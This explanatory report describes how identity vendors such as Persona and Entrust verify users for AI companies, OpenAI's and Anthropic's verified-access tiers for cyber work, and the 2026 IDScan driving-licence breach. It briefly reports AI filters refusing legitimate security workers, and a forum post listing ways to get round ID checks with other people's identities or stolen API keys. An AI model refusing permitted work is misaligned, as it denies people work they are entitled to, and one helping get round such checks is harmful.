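# Identity verification vendors as a security risk for AI platforms

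## How does an outsourced identity check work, and what records does it leave?

AI companies have begun to ask some users for a government ID and a selfie. Verified access is any arrangement in which an AI company opens a model, a feature or looser safeguards only to people or organisations it has identified. AI companies generally leave the checking to an identity vendor, a company that checks people's documents, faces or personal data for other companies, its clients. Anthropic, for example, sends some users of its Claude models to a vendor named Persona. In 2026, hackers stole at least 13 to 15 million driving licences from IDScan, an American identity vendor (Whittaker, 2026, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*).

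The practice began in banking, where firms must identify customers before serving them, a duty known as know your customer (KYC). Identity proofing is the technical term for establishing that a person is who they claim to be. The proofing volume of *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, divides the task into resolution (collecting enough evidence to single out one real person), validation (confirming that the evidence is genuine and its data accurate) and verification (confirming that the applicant is the person to whom the authorities issued the evidence). An online check uses a photographed document for resolution, software and outside databases for validation, and a selfie for verification.

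Under data protection law, the controller decides why and how to process personal data, the processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and instructions, and a sub-processor is a company the processor hires to do some of that work. In an outsourced check, the AI company is normally the controller and the vendor the processor, so vendors' privacy policies often refer readers to the client. A breach is unauthorised access to data, while an exposure is data or code left accessible to unauthorised people, whether or not anyone took it.

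### From the prompt to the result

Suppose an AI company that uses Persona asks a user to verify her identity. The company's software opens an "inquiry", Persona's term for a single identity check, and sends her to a page that Persona hosts. Clients can also embed Persona's screens in their own site or app. Some vendors go further and run the check under the client's brand, so a user may hardly notice that a second company is involved. Didit's *Verification Privacy Notice* (2026) covers these "white-label" flows.

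An identity check starts creating records before the user uploads anything. According to Persona's client guide *Understanding Inquiry details*, the entry for each session includes the time, the IP address, an approximate latitude and longitude, any use of a VPN, the type of device and a browser fingerprint (a set of technical traits that helps to recognise a particular machine). The vendor Entrust, which bought the British firm Onfido, offers clients a more detailed record, which may include fonts, battery information, accelerometer and gyroscope readings, pointer movements and touches (Entrust, 2026). Such signals are useful because a fraudster who pastes in one stolen identity after another moves through a form very differently from someone typing their own name.

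Next she photographs her document. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* asks for the physical original and rules out photocopies, screenshots and mobile driving licences, so each completed check of a Claude user includes a new photograph of a real card or passport. Clients can have Persona capture both sides. The back of a North American licence has a barcode that encodes much of the printed data.

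One photograph can produce several records. Ping Identity's *PingOne Platform APIs*, the developer documentation of another vendor, lists separate items that a client can fetch, including the front image, back image, barcode, cropped document, portrait and cropped signature. Entrust sells a variant of its document check that also takes a 1.5-second video of the document. The video is not used in the check, but Entrust stores it for the client to view later.

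Software then turns the picture into text. It reads the print by optical character recognition, and it may also read the barcode, the machine-readable lines at the foot of a passport page or, through the phone's short-range radio, the passport's chip. Entrust extracts the name, document number, date of birth, nationality, issuing country and expiry date. Documents often carry more information than a check needs, and the scan captures all of it. LexisNexis, whose IDVerse product does similar work, lists organ donor status and health information among the data it may collect from a scanned document. The extracted text is as useful to a thief as the image, because it lets anyone who holds a million pictures search them by name or birth date.

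The vendor then tests whether the document is authentic. Entrust's models check for signs of tampering in the document and its machine-readable parts, and for traces of editing software in the image file. Entrust also compares the document with identity information that has already leaked. The record at this point is a list of tests and their results. None of these tests can tell a licence's rightful owner from a thief who has stolen it. Stripe, the payments company, says it added a selfie to its own identity product because fraudsters can obtain genuine stolen documents.

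The user then takes selfies. By default, Persona's *Selfie Verification* collects three, with the head facing the centre, left and right. A liveness check then tests whether a real person is on camera, and not a photo, mask or generated video. This test has to keep changing because of generated faces. According to the version history in Persona's *Selfie Verifications*, all four releases of the liveness component since version 4.0 concern deepfakes, video-based attacks or injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a prepared video into the software instead of the camera's picture. Entrust's video-based check also records the user's voice, and produces a transcript and possibly a voiceprint.

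To match the faces, software converts the selfie and the portrait on the document into two sets of numbers, called face templates, and measures how close they are. In their policies, vendors usually call a template a scan of face geometry. Entrust states that it does not keep the templates after an ordinary check. It does keep them for clients who order its "Known Faces" service, which compares each new face with those from the same client's earlier checks and then adds it to the database. Jumio, another large vendor, also retains ID data and facial images and compares new submissions with those it has already processed. A company that wants to catch one person opening fifty accounts needs a stored record of faces, but that record is the part of the system a privacy-minded designer would most like to delete.

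The vendor may also consult outside sources, including credit bureaus, government registers, mobile networks, utilities and watchlists. Watchlists include sanctions lists, lists of politically exposed persons (holders of prominent public office and people close to them) and collections of adverse news. At a client's request, Entrust repeats the watchlist search every 24 hours, so the check has no clear end. Lookups can also add facts that the user never supplied. Under Persona's *Processor Privacy Policy* (2026), an identity check may collect previous names and addresses, gender, marital status and a Social Security number from the client or third parties.

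Finally, the vendor sends its result to the client. Entrust reports "Clear" or "Consider", gives reasons for a "Consider", and may attach a risk score. It leaves the decision about the user to the client. Persona returns a status such as approved, declined or needs review, either automatically or when the client's server requests it. If a check is inconclusive, the client can have Persona open a "case", which gathers the relevant material for a human reviewer, and a log lists every event in order. The AI company's software needs only the status to unlock a feature. The other records are kept for appeals, fraud investigations and audits, or remain because nobody has deleted them.

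An identity check can leave records even if the person abandons it. Under Entrust's (2025) policy for people in the United States, Entrust does not scan the face of someone who refuses consent, but it may still store the partial record and any photos or videos for up to three years, depending on the client's instructions.

### Where the copies settle

These records can be exposed through the client's access as well as the vendor's own storage. Through Persona's dashboard, a client's staff can open an inquiry and see the ID photo, the data extracted from it, the selfies, the user's network location and any watchlist matches. Anthropic says that Persona holds the images and that Anthropic does not copy or store them, but can view records on Persona's platform when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. This is safer than keeping a second set of images on Anthropic's servers, but an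 intruder who stole a sufficiently privileged Anthropic login to Persona could see the same records without breaking into Persona.

Software can access the records, as well as people. According to Persona's *Integration Guide*, a single request to its programming interface can return an inquiry and its related verifications, account and case. For an older version of the interface, Persona told developers to fetch photos from web links with the same credential they used for other requests. This credential, called an API key, works like a password for software, and anyone with a copy may be able to collect records in bulk. The vendor's safeguards don't cover copies of the data that the client has downloaded to its own systems.

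Persona publicly lists 17 outside companies as sub-processors. Ten are required for its service, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, MongoDB and Snowflake, and the other seven depend on which features a client chooses. Not all of them handle images of faces or passports. Stripe, for instance, handles card payments, and Persona names only Amazon, Google and MongoDB as possible processors of biometric data. The seven optional companies include OpenAI and Anthropic, which Persona lists for "Data Extraction and Analysis", so an AI company can be both a vendor's client and its subcontractor.

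Identity vendors also hire one another. Ping Identity lists fellow vendors Mitek and Veriff among the sub-processors of its verification product. Veriff and Inverid are also subcontractors to iProov for One Login, the British government's sign-in service, according to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*. Each firm may have its own rules for keeping data. In *Identity Verification as a Service (IDVaaS)*, a notice for a separate product that reads passport chips, Entrust promises to delete personal data after the check but adds that its sub-processors keep theirs on their own schedules.

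Some copies go to people outside the technical chain. Entrust uses outsourcing firms whose staff review documents by hand. If a client has asked for checks against lists of lost, stolen or fraudulent documents, Entrust may share a compromised document with London's Metropolitan Police, who can keep a copy. Support desks can also receive copies. A user whose check has failed may attach a picture of her passport to a complaint, which leaves the picture in a ticketing system that wasn't designed to hold passports. Persona asks people who contact it about privacy not to send copies of their ID.

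Deleting a record in one place may leave it in another. According to Persona's *How do I redact data, or set up a redaction policy?*, a client that deletes a user's account also deletes the inquiries under it, but deleting an inquiry leaves the account in place. Clients have to delete cases, lists and exports separately. Persona can automatically delete personal data across a client's whole organisation after a set time, but only if the client asks Persona to enable this. The release notes in Persona's *Government ID Verifications* list deletion of the birthplace taken from ID documents as an addition in version 5.10.2, which suggests that earlier versions did not delete it.

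Backups are harder to judge from outside. Firms keep them in case a database fails, and a record deleted from the live system can remain in a backup until that backup expires. Persona states that it retains no copies of deleted data, but the same guidance gives no details about backups.

### Checking an age or an organisation

An age check only concerns the user's age, so in principle it doesn't require a name. Persona can estimate age from a selfie alone. It says that the facial measurements it uses for this do not uniquely identify the user and that it deletes them as soon as it has a result. But the data collected depends on the method. If the estimate is too uncertain or the client prefers documents, the user may have to provide the same passport and matching selfie as in an identity check, and Persona may also consult credit bureaus or their mobile carrier.

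Persona can keep very different records of identical pictures, depending on whether they were submitted for an age check or an identity check. After an age check, it deletes all personal data immediately unless the client directs it to keep some for fraud prevention. After an identity check, it follows the client's instructions and may keep face scans for up to three years after the person's last interaction with Persona.

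To verify an organisation, Anthropic asks for its legal name, address and business registration number, which in many countries anyone can find in a public register. It also asks the person who completes the process for a government ID and a phone with a camera, in case a selfie is necessary. An employee who verifies on her firm's behalf may therefore leave a photo of her own passport with the vendor.

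### Why nobody can reset a face

A stolen password stops working once its owner changes it, but replacing an identity document gives weaker protection. The new licence or passport often has a new number, but the owner's name and date of birth stay the same, and a clean scan of the old document still shows a plausible expiry date. A business that looks only at the scan, without checking with the issuing authority or against a list of compromised documents, can't tell that the owner has replaced the document.

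People cannot replace their faces after a leak. Faces are not secret, though. The authentication volume of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) notes that anyone can obtain a facial image by taking a picture, and NIST therefore accepts biometrics only in combination with a physical device. A leaked selfie alone gives a thief little that a social media profile would not. But a vendor holds the face together with a legal name, a document number, a birth date and perhaps a home address, along with views from several angles that could help someone build a deepfake of that person. Liveness checks exist to stop such fakes, and they need to work at every service where a thief might try the stolen identity, not only at the one that lost it.

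NIST notes that template protection schemes can make a face template revocable, like a password, but that few are available. Revoking a template would not help much if the photograph behind it had also leaked, since software can compute a new template from the picture. Entrust's American policy allows it to keep face scans for up to 365 days and photos and videos for up to three years, so an image can outlast its template by two years.

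In its *Notification of Data Security Incident* (2026), IDScan offered victims free credit monitoring and identity protection services, and pointed Americans to fraud alerts and credit freezes. These measures can reveal some misuse of a stolen identity or make it harder to open a loan in the victim's name, but the birth date, face and scanned licence remain as useful as before elsewhere.

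## Which AI services ask for an identity check, and who carries it out?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic both offer verified access, and neither asks every user for an ID. They ask when a customer wants certain models or looser safeguards, when an account looks suspicious, or when the user may be a child. Persona works for both companies but does not carry out every check.

### OpenAI's checks on developers

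OpenAI was already a client of Persona before it began asking developers for government ID. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), Persona screened new sign-ups against more than 100 sanctions and warning lists. In April 2025 OpenAI added a process called Verified Organization, which required someone in an organisation to show a government ID before the organisation could use some advanced models through the API (the interface that lets other companies' software call a model). One ID could verify one organisation every 90 days.

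OpenAI has since tightened the limit. Under its *API Organization Verification*, a person can verify only one account or organisation, and anyone who tries to verify several may lose access. OpenAI now separates identity verification, which requires a person's ID and sometimes a selfie, from business verification, which requires a firm's legal name, address, official documents and sometimes a tax or registration number. Some products require both, but advertisers need only business verification.

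Approval for one product or workspace may not carry over to another. People whom OpenAI turns down keep their existing access, but support staff cannot override or explain the result.

The help page does not name the vendor. Developers who encountered the check in 2025 named Persona, including in a long complaint on OpenAI's developer forum, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*.

### Daybreak Blue, Daybreak Red and GPT-6 Cyber

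Cybersecurity has the most elaborate rules because attackers and defenders want the same help. For example, defenders use exploit code to prove that a flaw is serious, while criminals use it to break in. OpenAI's automated filters can't reliably tell the two uses apart, and by August 2026 many legitimate security workers were running into refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

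In February 2026, OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, under which its models refused fewer requests from people who verified their identity with a photo of a government ID. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted in April that Persona processed the photos. In August, OpenAI divided the programme, now called Daybreak, into two tiers.

Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, responding to break-ins and checking patches. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, it reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Sol, but the newest and strongest, GPT-6.2 Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the organisation also has Daybreak Red. Individuals aged 18 or over can apply for Blue, but they need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, a small device that proves at sign-in that the account holder is present. A passkey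 stored on a phone does not count.

Under these rules, the same person may have to go through the identity check more than once. OpenAI withdraws access if a user's security setup lapses, and the user must then fix the setup and verify again. After discovering a fault in its verification process, it also withdrew Blue access from some individual accounts, apologised, and told the holders to reapply. Each repeated check may leave the vendor with another photograph of the same document.

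Daybreak Red gives access to models that OpenAI has trained for security work, including exploit development. OpenAI announced both tiers as open to approved individuals, but its current guide limits Red applications to organisations, although a few individuals may have access as an exception. For enterprises, OpenAI may review the organisation instead of checking individual IDs, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval.

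GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026 with the post *GPT‑6 Cyber*, requires a higher level of access than ordinary Red. An organisation that already has Red needs separate approval for this model, and OpenAI must verify the organisation's security setup. API requests must come from network addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of its models on advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0%. The test concentrated on the riskiest requests, so it understates how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, but it does show how much an impostor would gain by getting Red access.

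### Anthropic's selective checks

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for ID in April 2026. A spokesperson said the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity looked fraudulent or abusive, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic adds limited biometric ID verification from Persona to Claude*. In June, Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic described the checks more narrowly, as a way to appeal for users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned. The Miami Herald pointed out that Anthropic's written policy is broader. The company's help page also mentions access to "certain capabilities" and routine integrity checks, neither of which requires suspicion of the user.

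Anthropic's revised privacy policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, lets it collect an image of a user's ID and the information on it, a photo or video of their face, face templates, and the result of the check. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported that the changes cover only consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans). Business customers have separate terms, but their staff may still have to complete an ID check if they apply for looser cyber safeguards.

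Those applications go through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which had one access tier until October 6, 2026 and now has three. Every applicant must verify as an individual or a business, and other requirements depend on the tier.

Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a reported flaw is real. It is the only tier open to individuals, such as independent researchers and people who hunt for flaws for rewards. An organisation must also attest that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof besides the password) and replaces its API keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, Anthropic will require sign-in methods that resist phishing and will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two days.

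Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission to find weaknesses. Up to 75 people can use it. The organisation must attest to background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outbound network traffic, and provide evidence of real work in the field. A testing firm can qualify with one strong proof, such as a professional accreditation or a recent credit in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. A smaller firm without such a proof must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. A thief with someone else's passport would have far more trouble producing this evidence than passing a document check.

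Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 people who test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Applicants must show that they are authorized to test these systems and describe what they can't do with Red Team Access.

Anthropic takes the applicant's word for much of this, but its software enforces some of it. For example, a workspace on the developer platform stays inactive until its key settings meet the requirements. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards. The safeguards for research biology still apply in every tier, even to verified penetration testers.

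Customers who want less restricted access to Claude must go through an identity check under Anthropic's rules, even if they use Claude through Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or Amazon's cloud. They have to create an Anthropic account, link their cloud account to it, and apply to Anthropic directly.

### Age checks, and the spread of one vendor

Anthropic doesn't allow anyone under 18 to use Claude. Some US states require app stores to verify users' ages and share the information with developers, and Anthropic uses it to keep minors off its mobile app. SQ Magazine reported in June 2026 that Anthropic can ask existing users who seem to be under 18 for proof of age through Yoti, another identity vendor, which can estimate age from a selfie. Gizmodo described the Persona check as age verification too, but Anthropic's page describes it as an identity check.

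OpenAI predicts whether a ChatGPT account belongs to a minor from signals such as conversation topics and times of use, and applies teen protections to accounts it places in that group. An adult wrongly identified as a minor can correct the mistake through Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the company receives a date of birth or an age prediction, but never the ID or selfie. Users may cover the document number before uploading a picture of their ID. OpenAI's page on organisation verification does not include either assurance for developers.

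OpenAI's age check is compulsory in Italy. *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* names Persona as the vendor for active accounts, but users whose accounts OpenAI deactivated because they missed the deadline can recover them through Stripe. They may then also have to verify their age with Persona, because the Stripe check restores access without removing the teen protections.

| Check | Vendor | Source |
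|---|---|---|
| Claude identity checks | Persona | Anthropic |
| Claude age checks | Yoti | SQ Magazine |
| ChatGPT age checks | Persona | OpenAI |
| Recovery of deactivated ChatGPT accounts in Italy | Stripe | OpenAI |
| OpenAI organisation verification | Persona in 2025; OpenAI's current page names no vendor | Developer forum |
| OpenAI cyber access for individuals | Persona in April 2026; OpenAI's current guide names no vendor | Willison |

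Persona's current role in Anthropic's identity checks and ChatGPT's age checks is public. Its role in OpenAI's developer and cyber checks was public earlier, but OpenAI may have changed vendors since. The overlap matters most for people who work with both companies' models. A security researcher who verified with OpenAI in spring 2026 and with Anthropic in the autumn probably gave Persona the same passport twice, under separate instructions from each company.

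OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs in their identity checks, so a person whose phone could present a signed proof of identity must still photograph a physical ID. Neither company explains the refusal on its help page.

### Why the companies check, and what the evidence shows

The companies say they check identity mainly to prevent misuse. When OpenAI introduced organisation verification in 2025, it blamed a small minority of developers who deliberately broke its usage policies. Anthropic says its checks help it prevent abuse, enforce its policies and meet legal obligations. ID checks could plausibly help with enforcement. A banned user can return within minutes with a new email address, but if each person may verify only one account, they would also need a second identity.

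OpenAI wrote in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) that broader access to cyber tools depends on greater confidence in who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. An ID check helps only with the first. A genuine passport does not show that its holder has permission to attack a particular server, so the companies have to rely on attestations, proof of past work and monitoring for that. Anthropic normally requires people in its programme to let it retain their usage data so it can monitor for misuse.

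Some customers suspect a commercial motive. The customer who posted the forum complaint argued that OpenAI wanted to stop distillation, in which a developer collects one model's answers and trains another model on them. OpenAI had said that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models. But OpenAI's stated reason for the ID checks in 2025 was unsafe use, and the link to distillation is the customer's inference. The customer also wrote that someone could get around the checks by showing a real ID, paying other people to show theirs, using stolen accounts or API keys, or collecting conversations that users have shared publicly.

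The newer rules close some of these gaps. Physical security keys make accounts harder to steal, and a stolen API key is less useful if it expires within a week, but these two measures apply only to the cyber programmes. The limit of one account per person forces a copier to recruit a new person for every account. A well-funded group can still pay people to verify honestly and hand over their access.

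Export controls and sanctions are also relevant to ID checks. OpenAI accepts IDs only from countries and territories it supports, and its sanctions screening began before its ID checks. In June 2026, soon after users noticed Anthropic's new privacy policy, a US export-control directive forced the company to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models for a time. Press coverage discussed the policy and the withdrawal together, but Anthropic said the policy had nothing to do with its newest models. The timing supports this, since the ID checks had begun two months earlier. Italy's age rule is the clearest example of a legal duty. Anthropic's help page mentions legal obligations without naming any.

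It is much harder to find out whether the checks work. OpenAI's and Anthropic's announcements explain the aims and controls, but include no figures on how many abusers the checks have stopped, how many banned users have come back, or how often a false document has passed. The fault in Daybreak Blue's verification shows that errors can affect live accounts, but OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what went wrong or how many accounts it affected. Without such figures, the case for ID checks rests on reasoning about incentives, which is fairly strong for casual abusers but weak for states and organised criminals, who can get hold of real people's documents.

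Anthropic has also tried an approach that requires identifying fewer users. It argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the greatest danger comes from letting users prompt a powerful model directly, and that the risk is much lower if they receive only a finished product, such as a suggested patch. Under the Cyber Verification Program, security firms can therefore seek approval to use Claude on behalf of customers who never prompt it themselves. The firm has to verify, but Anthropic doesn't require the same of each customer's staff. This arrangement doesn't serve researchers who need to work with the model themselves, the group the higher tiers are meant for.

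### What users object to

Many objections are that the check is disproportionate. One commenter on OpenAI's forum had been through such a check only twice before, to see sensitive US tax records and to make a large bank transfer from abroad. He accepted both as necessary, but saw no comparable reason to scan his face for an AI service. A customer in Germany had paid a year in advance for a chatbot service built on OpenAI's models, and then could use only the GPT-4 generation. Another user defended the rule, arguing that OpenAI could not open technology this valuable without holding people accountable.

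The lawyer Tanya Chib objected to the wording of Anthropic's privacy policy, which describes the identity check as optional but doesn't specify what happens if users refuse. She argued that under the European Union's data protection law, consent is valid only if people can refuse without detriment. OpenAI tells users who fail a check that they can keep their existing access. That limits the harm, but a developer who needs a restricted model for a paying client is still worse off for refusing.

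Age checks can also shut out people who have done nothing wrong. In *Help with age verification*, a thread on a forum for blind and low-vision users of Apple devices, Seamus (2026) described trouble getting Claude's age check to recognise his face. He got through in November with Yoti's app, more than six months after the first replies to his question. He found the app accessible but still had trouble positioning his face.

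Other users object to Persona itself because one of its investors is Founders Fund, which Peter Thiel co-founded. Thiel also co-founded Palantir, whose technology US immigration authorities use for surveillance. Founders Fund has also invested in Anthropic, according to Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*. Persona's chief operating officer, Christie Kim, replied that Thiel has no seat on the board and no part in running the company. Persona also said it does not work with federal agencies, including those that handle immigration.

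Persona lost the messaging platform Discord as a client in the same dispute. Discord tested Persona's age checks in February 2026, and users objected to Thiel's investment. After researchers found Persona's code exposed on a government-authorised server, Discord apologised for failing to explain the test and dropped the plan. Anthropic chose Persona two months later and has responded to its own users' concerns mainly by promising limits on the data. It says it doesn't train models on verification data, collects only the minimum it needs, and contractually limits Persona to using the data for verification and fraud prevention. For people who distrust Persona's owners, the value of these promises depends on whether Anthropic can enforce them.

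## How did licence scans held by IDScan.net end up for sale?

IDScan, the Louisiana vendor that lost millions of driving licence records in 2026, mostly serves businesses that check ID in person, such as car rental firms, cannabis dispensaries and gun stores. When an employee scans a visitor's licence, IDScan's VeriScan software stores the record in IDScan's cloud so the business can recognise the ID next time. No source connects the stolen records to users of AI services. But IDScan, like Persona, held copies of government IDs for many clients, and journalists traced how those copies ended up for sale.

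### The Nexus listing

On August 31, 2026, a new member of the Russian cybercrime forum Exploit advertised a search site called Nexus. The seller, "databroker1", had no track record on the forum, according to the *Flash Report* (2026) by ZeroFox, a threat intelligence company. Anyone could register and search for free, preview a record with the sensitive parts hidden, and pay to see the rest.

The seller claimed to have 153,347,439 driving licences from the United States and Canada, according to Tom's Guide's *Over 150 million driver's licenses stolen in massive data breach*. Nexus also listed more than 10 million ID cards, more than three million travel documents or international IDs, and at least 579,000 medical cards. The seller attributed the scans to an unnamed "major identity verification company", and claimed to have been copying its data for over a year and to be adding about 500,000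 documents a day.

The seller had picked the Virginia licence of Brian Krebs, a cybercrime journalist, as a free sample, and a source alerted him. Krebs reported on his site, Krebs on Security (2026), that a blank search of Nexus returned about 172 million records (11.5 million pages of roughly 15 results each), close to the total the seller advertised for all types of document. The count doesn't show how many different people the records covered, and some records had no photos. The number of licences also rose by nearly 400,000 in 24 hours.

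To check whether the records were real, Krebs asked more than a dozen friends and relatives if he could search for their licences. He found nine of them. Each image's filename included a date and time, and all nine people confirmed that they had been travelling on or very close to that date.

### From a rental counter to IDScan

Krebs first suspected airports, but the evidence did not fit. He found no passports in the data, and on the day of his own scan, in June 2025, he had shown airport security a passport instead of his licence. Two federal employees had also used other ID at the airport, but showed their licences later that day when they rented cars from Hertz. Another person in the data had not flown recently, but had been renting from Hertz for months.

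The best clue came from the record of Krebs's mother. Her scans and his were timestamped a few seconds apart, and he and his mother had handed their licences to the same Hertz employee at the same moment. Krebs remembered the employee keeping the cards behind the counter for several minutes, but not whether anyone had put them in a machine.

Hertz could not be the only source, because the security researcher Zach Edwards's licence was also in Nexus and he had not rented a car. His scan dated from a trip to Las Vegas in August 2026. He had shown his licence at the airport, his hotel and the dispensary Planet13, but he was sure only that the dispensary had scanned it. IDScan's website listed Hertz as a client, and the company had announced an exclusive agreement with Planet13 in 2022. Its documentation described scanning in infrared and ultraviolet light, and Krebs's record included images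 of both kinds.

The evidence was circumstantial, but several independent pieces of it pointed to IDScan. On September 1, the day Krebs published his findings, the FBI's New Orleans office opened an investigation into an apparent breach involving the company. Nexus went offline shortly after Krebs's report appeared.

### What IDScan confirmed

IDScan learned of the theft from outsiders. It told state authorities that it had received information around September 1, including from the FBI, and its marketing chief told Krebs that his updates had helped its investigation. According to dates IDScan gave later, the intruder had been in its systems for about five months by then.

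In a notice published on September 4, the company acknowledged that someone "may have accessed and/or copied" customer information in its cloud, but gave no number of victims. Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans* that the web page had an instruction for search engines not to list it. The press did not cover the notice until September 10.

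IDScan said in that notice that "full access to the information required payment". Smalley read this as an attempt to play down the breach, while Whittaker thought it implied that the hackers were demanding a ransom. A simpler explanation is that IDScan's staff had seen only the free previews on Nexus, where buyers paid for each full record.

On September 17, IDScan told the attorney general of Illinois that its preliminary estimate was 13 to 15 million people affected and that the intrusion began on April 1. Gonzales (2026) reported in *IDScan Breach Filing* on September 28 that a filing listed 13 million. The next day IDScan updated its public notice, moving the start of the intrusion to April 4 and keeping September 2 as the end. It also stated that the breach affected only VeriScan, and added dates of birth, contact details and passport numbers to the data the intruder might have reached.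 The *Notification of Data Security Incident* still doesn't give the number of victims or explain how the intruder got in.

Krebs went further than the company. In Krebs on Security's *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms* (2026), published on December 2, he concluded that someone had been siphoning the images from IDScan "in real time". The main accounts differ as follows:

| | IDScan | The seller | Krebs |
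|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 4 to September 2, 2026 | More than a year before August 31, 2026 | Copying in real time |
| Amount | 13 to 15 million people (preliminary) | More than 153 million licences, plus other documents | Seller's total probably not exaggerated |
| Source | VeriScan's cloud | An unnamed identity vendor and its business clients | IDScan |

The figures may be consistent, because IDScan counted people and the seller counted records. A regular dispensary customer could have dozens of scans on file. But if 153 million licence records covered only 15 million people, each would have about ten on average, which seems high for a database with so many car rentals.

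Krebs's small test also suggests that IDScan's estimate is low. Fifteen million is about one in 25 people in the United States and Canada, so a dozen people picked at random would probably include one victim at most, but he found nine. His friends and relatives were not a random sample, since they probably travel more than average and some travelled together, but the gap is still large. IDScan has not explained how it arrived at its figure, and Whittaker noted that the company has not said whether it has the logs to count the victims properly.

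### Did the intruder copy the scans live or from storage?

Krebs's licence scan was about ten months old on April 4, 2026. If IDScan's dates are right, the intruder must have taken the scan from storage rather than capturing it as the Hertz employee made it, so the theft was possible only because nobody had deleted the copy.

The seller's account is consistent with live copying, but also with copying from storage. "Over a year" before August 31, 2026 could mean that the copying began in July 2025, for example, in which case Krebs's scan also came from storage. The intruder could have copied it live only if they were already inside by June 2025, 14 months before the listing.

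Edwards's scan fits both accounts. It shows that someone was still copying new records in August 2026, at most a few weeks after the scan was made. The jump of nearly 400,000 licences in a day also suggests ongoing copying, but is weaker evidence, since a seller could have copied a large archive earlier and uploaded it in batches to make the supply look fresh.

IDScan advertises more than 21 million verifications a month, or about 105 million over five months. That is well short of the seller's total of 153 million, even if every verification produced a licence scan that the intruder copied. So if IDScan's dates and the seller's total are both right, a large part of the scans must have been old records. At 400,000 licences a day, however, collecting 153 million would take about 383 days, which is close to the "over a year" in the advertisement. That match is suggestive, but the daily rate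 comes from a single day's growth.

April 4 may also be only the earliest activity that IDScan's investigators could find. Companies often keep access logs for a limited time, so records of any earlier intrusion may be gone. The longer period comes only from the seller, who had an interest in making the supply sound large and reliable. News coverage has tended to obscure that source. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack*, wrote that Krebs had reported a year-long theft, but Krebs was quoting the seller's advertisement.

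Automatically deleted scans could settle the question. Some VeriScan clients may have set the software to delete scans after, for example, 30 days. If Nexus contained a 2025 scan from one of those clients, someone must have copied it before the software deleted it, and so before April 2026. Nobody has published such a test, and the site is now offline. Krebs told a reader that nobody he knew had a copy of the database.

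### Why VeriScan held so many old scans

New VeriScan accounts are set to "Collect all" and keep all records in IDScan's cloud unless the client changes the settings, according to the company's help page *How can I control what visitor data is collected and retained?*. The records can include high-resolution scans of both sides of the ID, the cropped portrait, and webcam photos of the visitor. An older help page, *Collect All Customer Information/Personally Identifiable Information (PII) Indefinitely*, describes the same default for earlier versions of VeriScan.

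VeriScan can delete records automatically after a set period, from eight hours to one year. Krebs reported on December 2 that customers on Basic, the cheapest plan, could not change the default retention setting. But IDScan's current help page lists full automatic deletion as available on every plan. The page's wording differs slightly from the sentence Krebs quoted, so IDScan may have edited the page.

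Even on the current terms, clients who pay more get better privacy options. Basic clients can collect everything or nothing, while those on Premium and higher plans can also choose to collect only anonymised data or selected fields. Only the two highest plans let clients delete personal details after a set time and keep the rest, such as visitor statistics. A small shop that wants to know how many customers came in last month therefore has a reason to keep every licence scan.

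Another setting replaces the ID number with a hash, a scrambled value that still lets the software recognise a returning card. Every plan includes it, but it is off by default. Because federal law restricts copying US military IDs, VeriScan does delete images of those automatically unless the client turns that protection off. IDScan could evidently make deletion the default for other IDs too.

Craig Allen Keefner, an analyst whose organisation surveyed 26 vendors of ID-scanning products after the breach, blames this design more than any failing specific to IDScan. He argues that the industry treats a scan as a record to archive, although the business usually needs only a yes-or-no answer. If IDScan's dates are correct, he is right about Krebs's licence, because a 90-day limit would have removed the scan long before the intrusion.

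Shorter retention would not have prevented the whole theft, though. If every client had used a 30-day limit, the intruder would have found about 21 million scans in April and could then have copied each new batch until September. The total could still have passed 100 million. When copying is continuous, the length of time an intruder has access (dwell time) matters as much as the age of the records.

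IDScan's website still listed the casino company Caesars Entertainment as a client when Krebs published his report. Caesars told him that it had not been a client since February 2025, had no active VeriScan accounts at the time of the incident, and had not authorised IDScan to retain data from its accounts. It also said IDScan had assured it that the incident should not affect it. Caesars had to pass on the vendor's assurance, which shows how little a former client can check for itself, though its statement does not show that IDScan kept any Caesars data.

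### How did the intruder get in?

By early December 2026, IDScan had not said how the intruder got in. The best clue is in its Illinois filing, in which the company reported that after the breach it "further restricted access to its APIs, including for client accounts", and shut some of them down. The seller had claimed access to IDScan's business clients as well as to IDScan itself.

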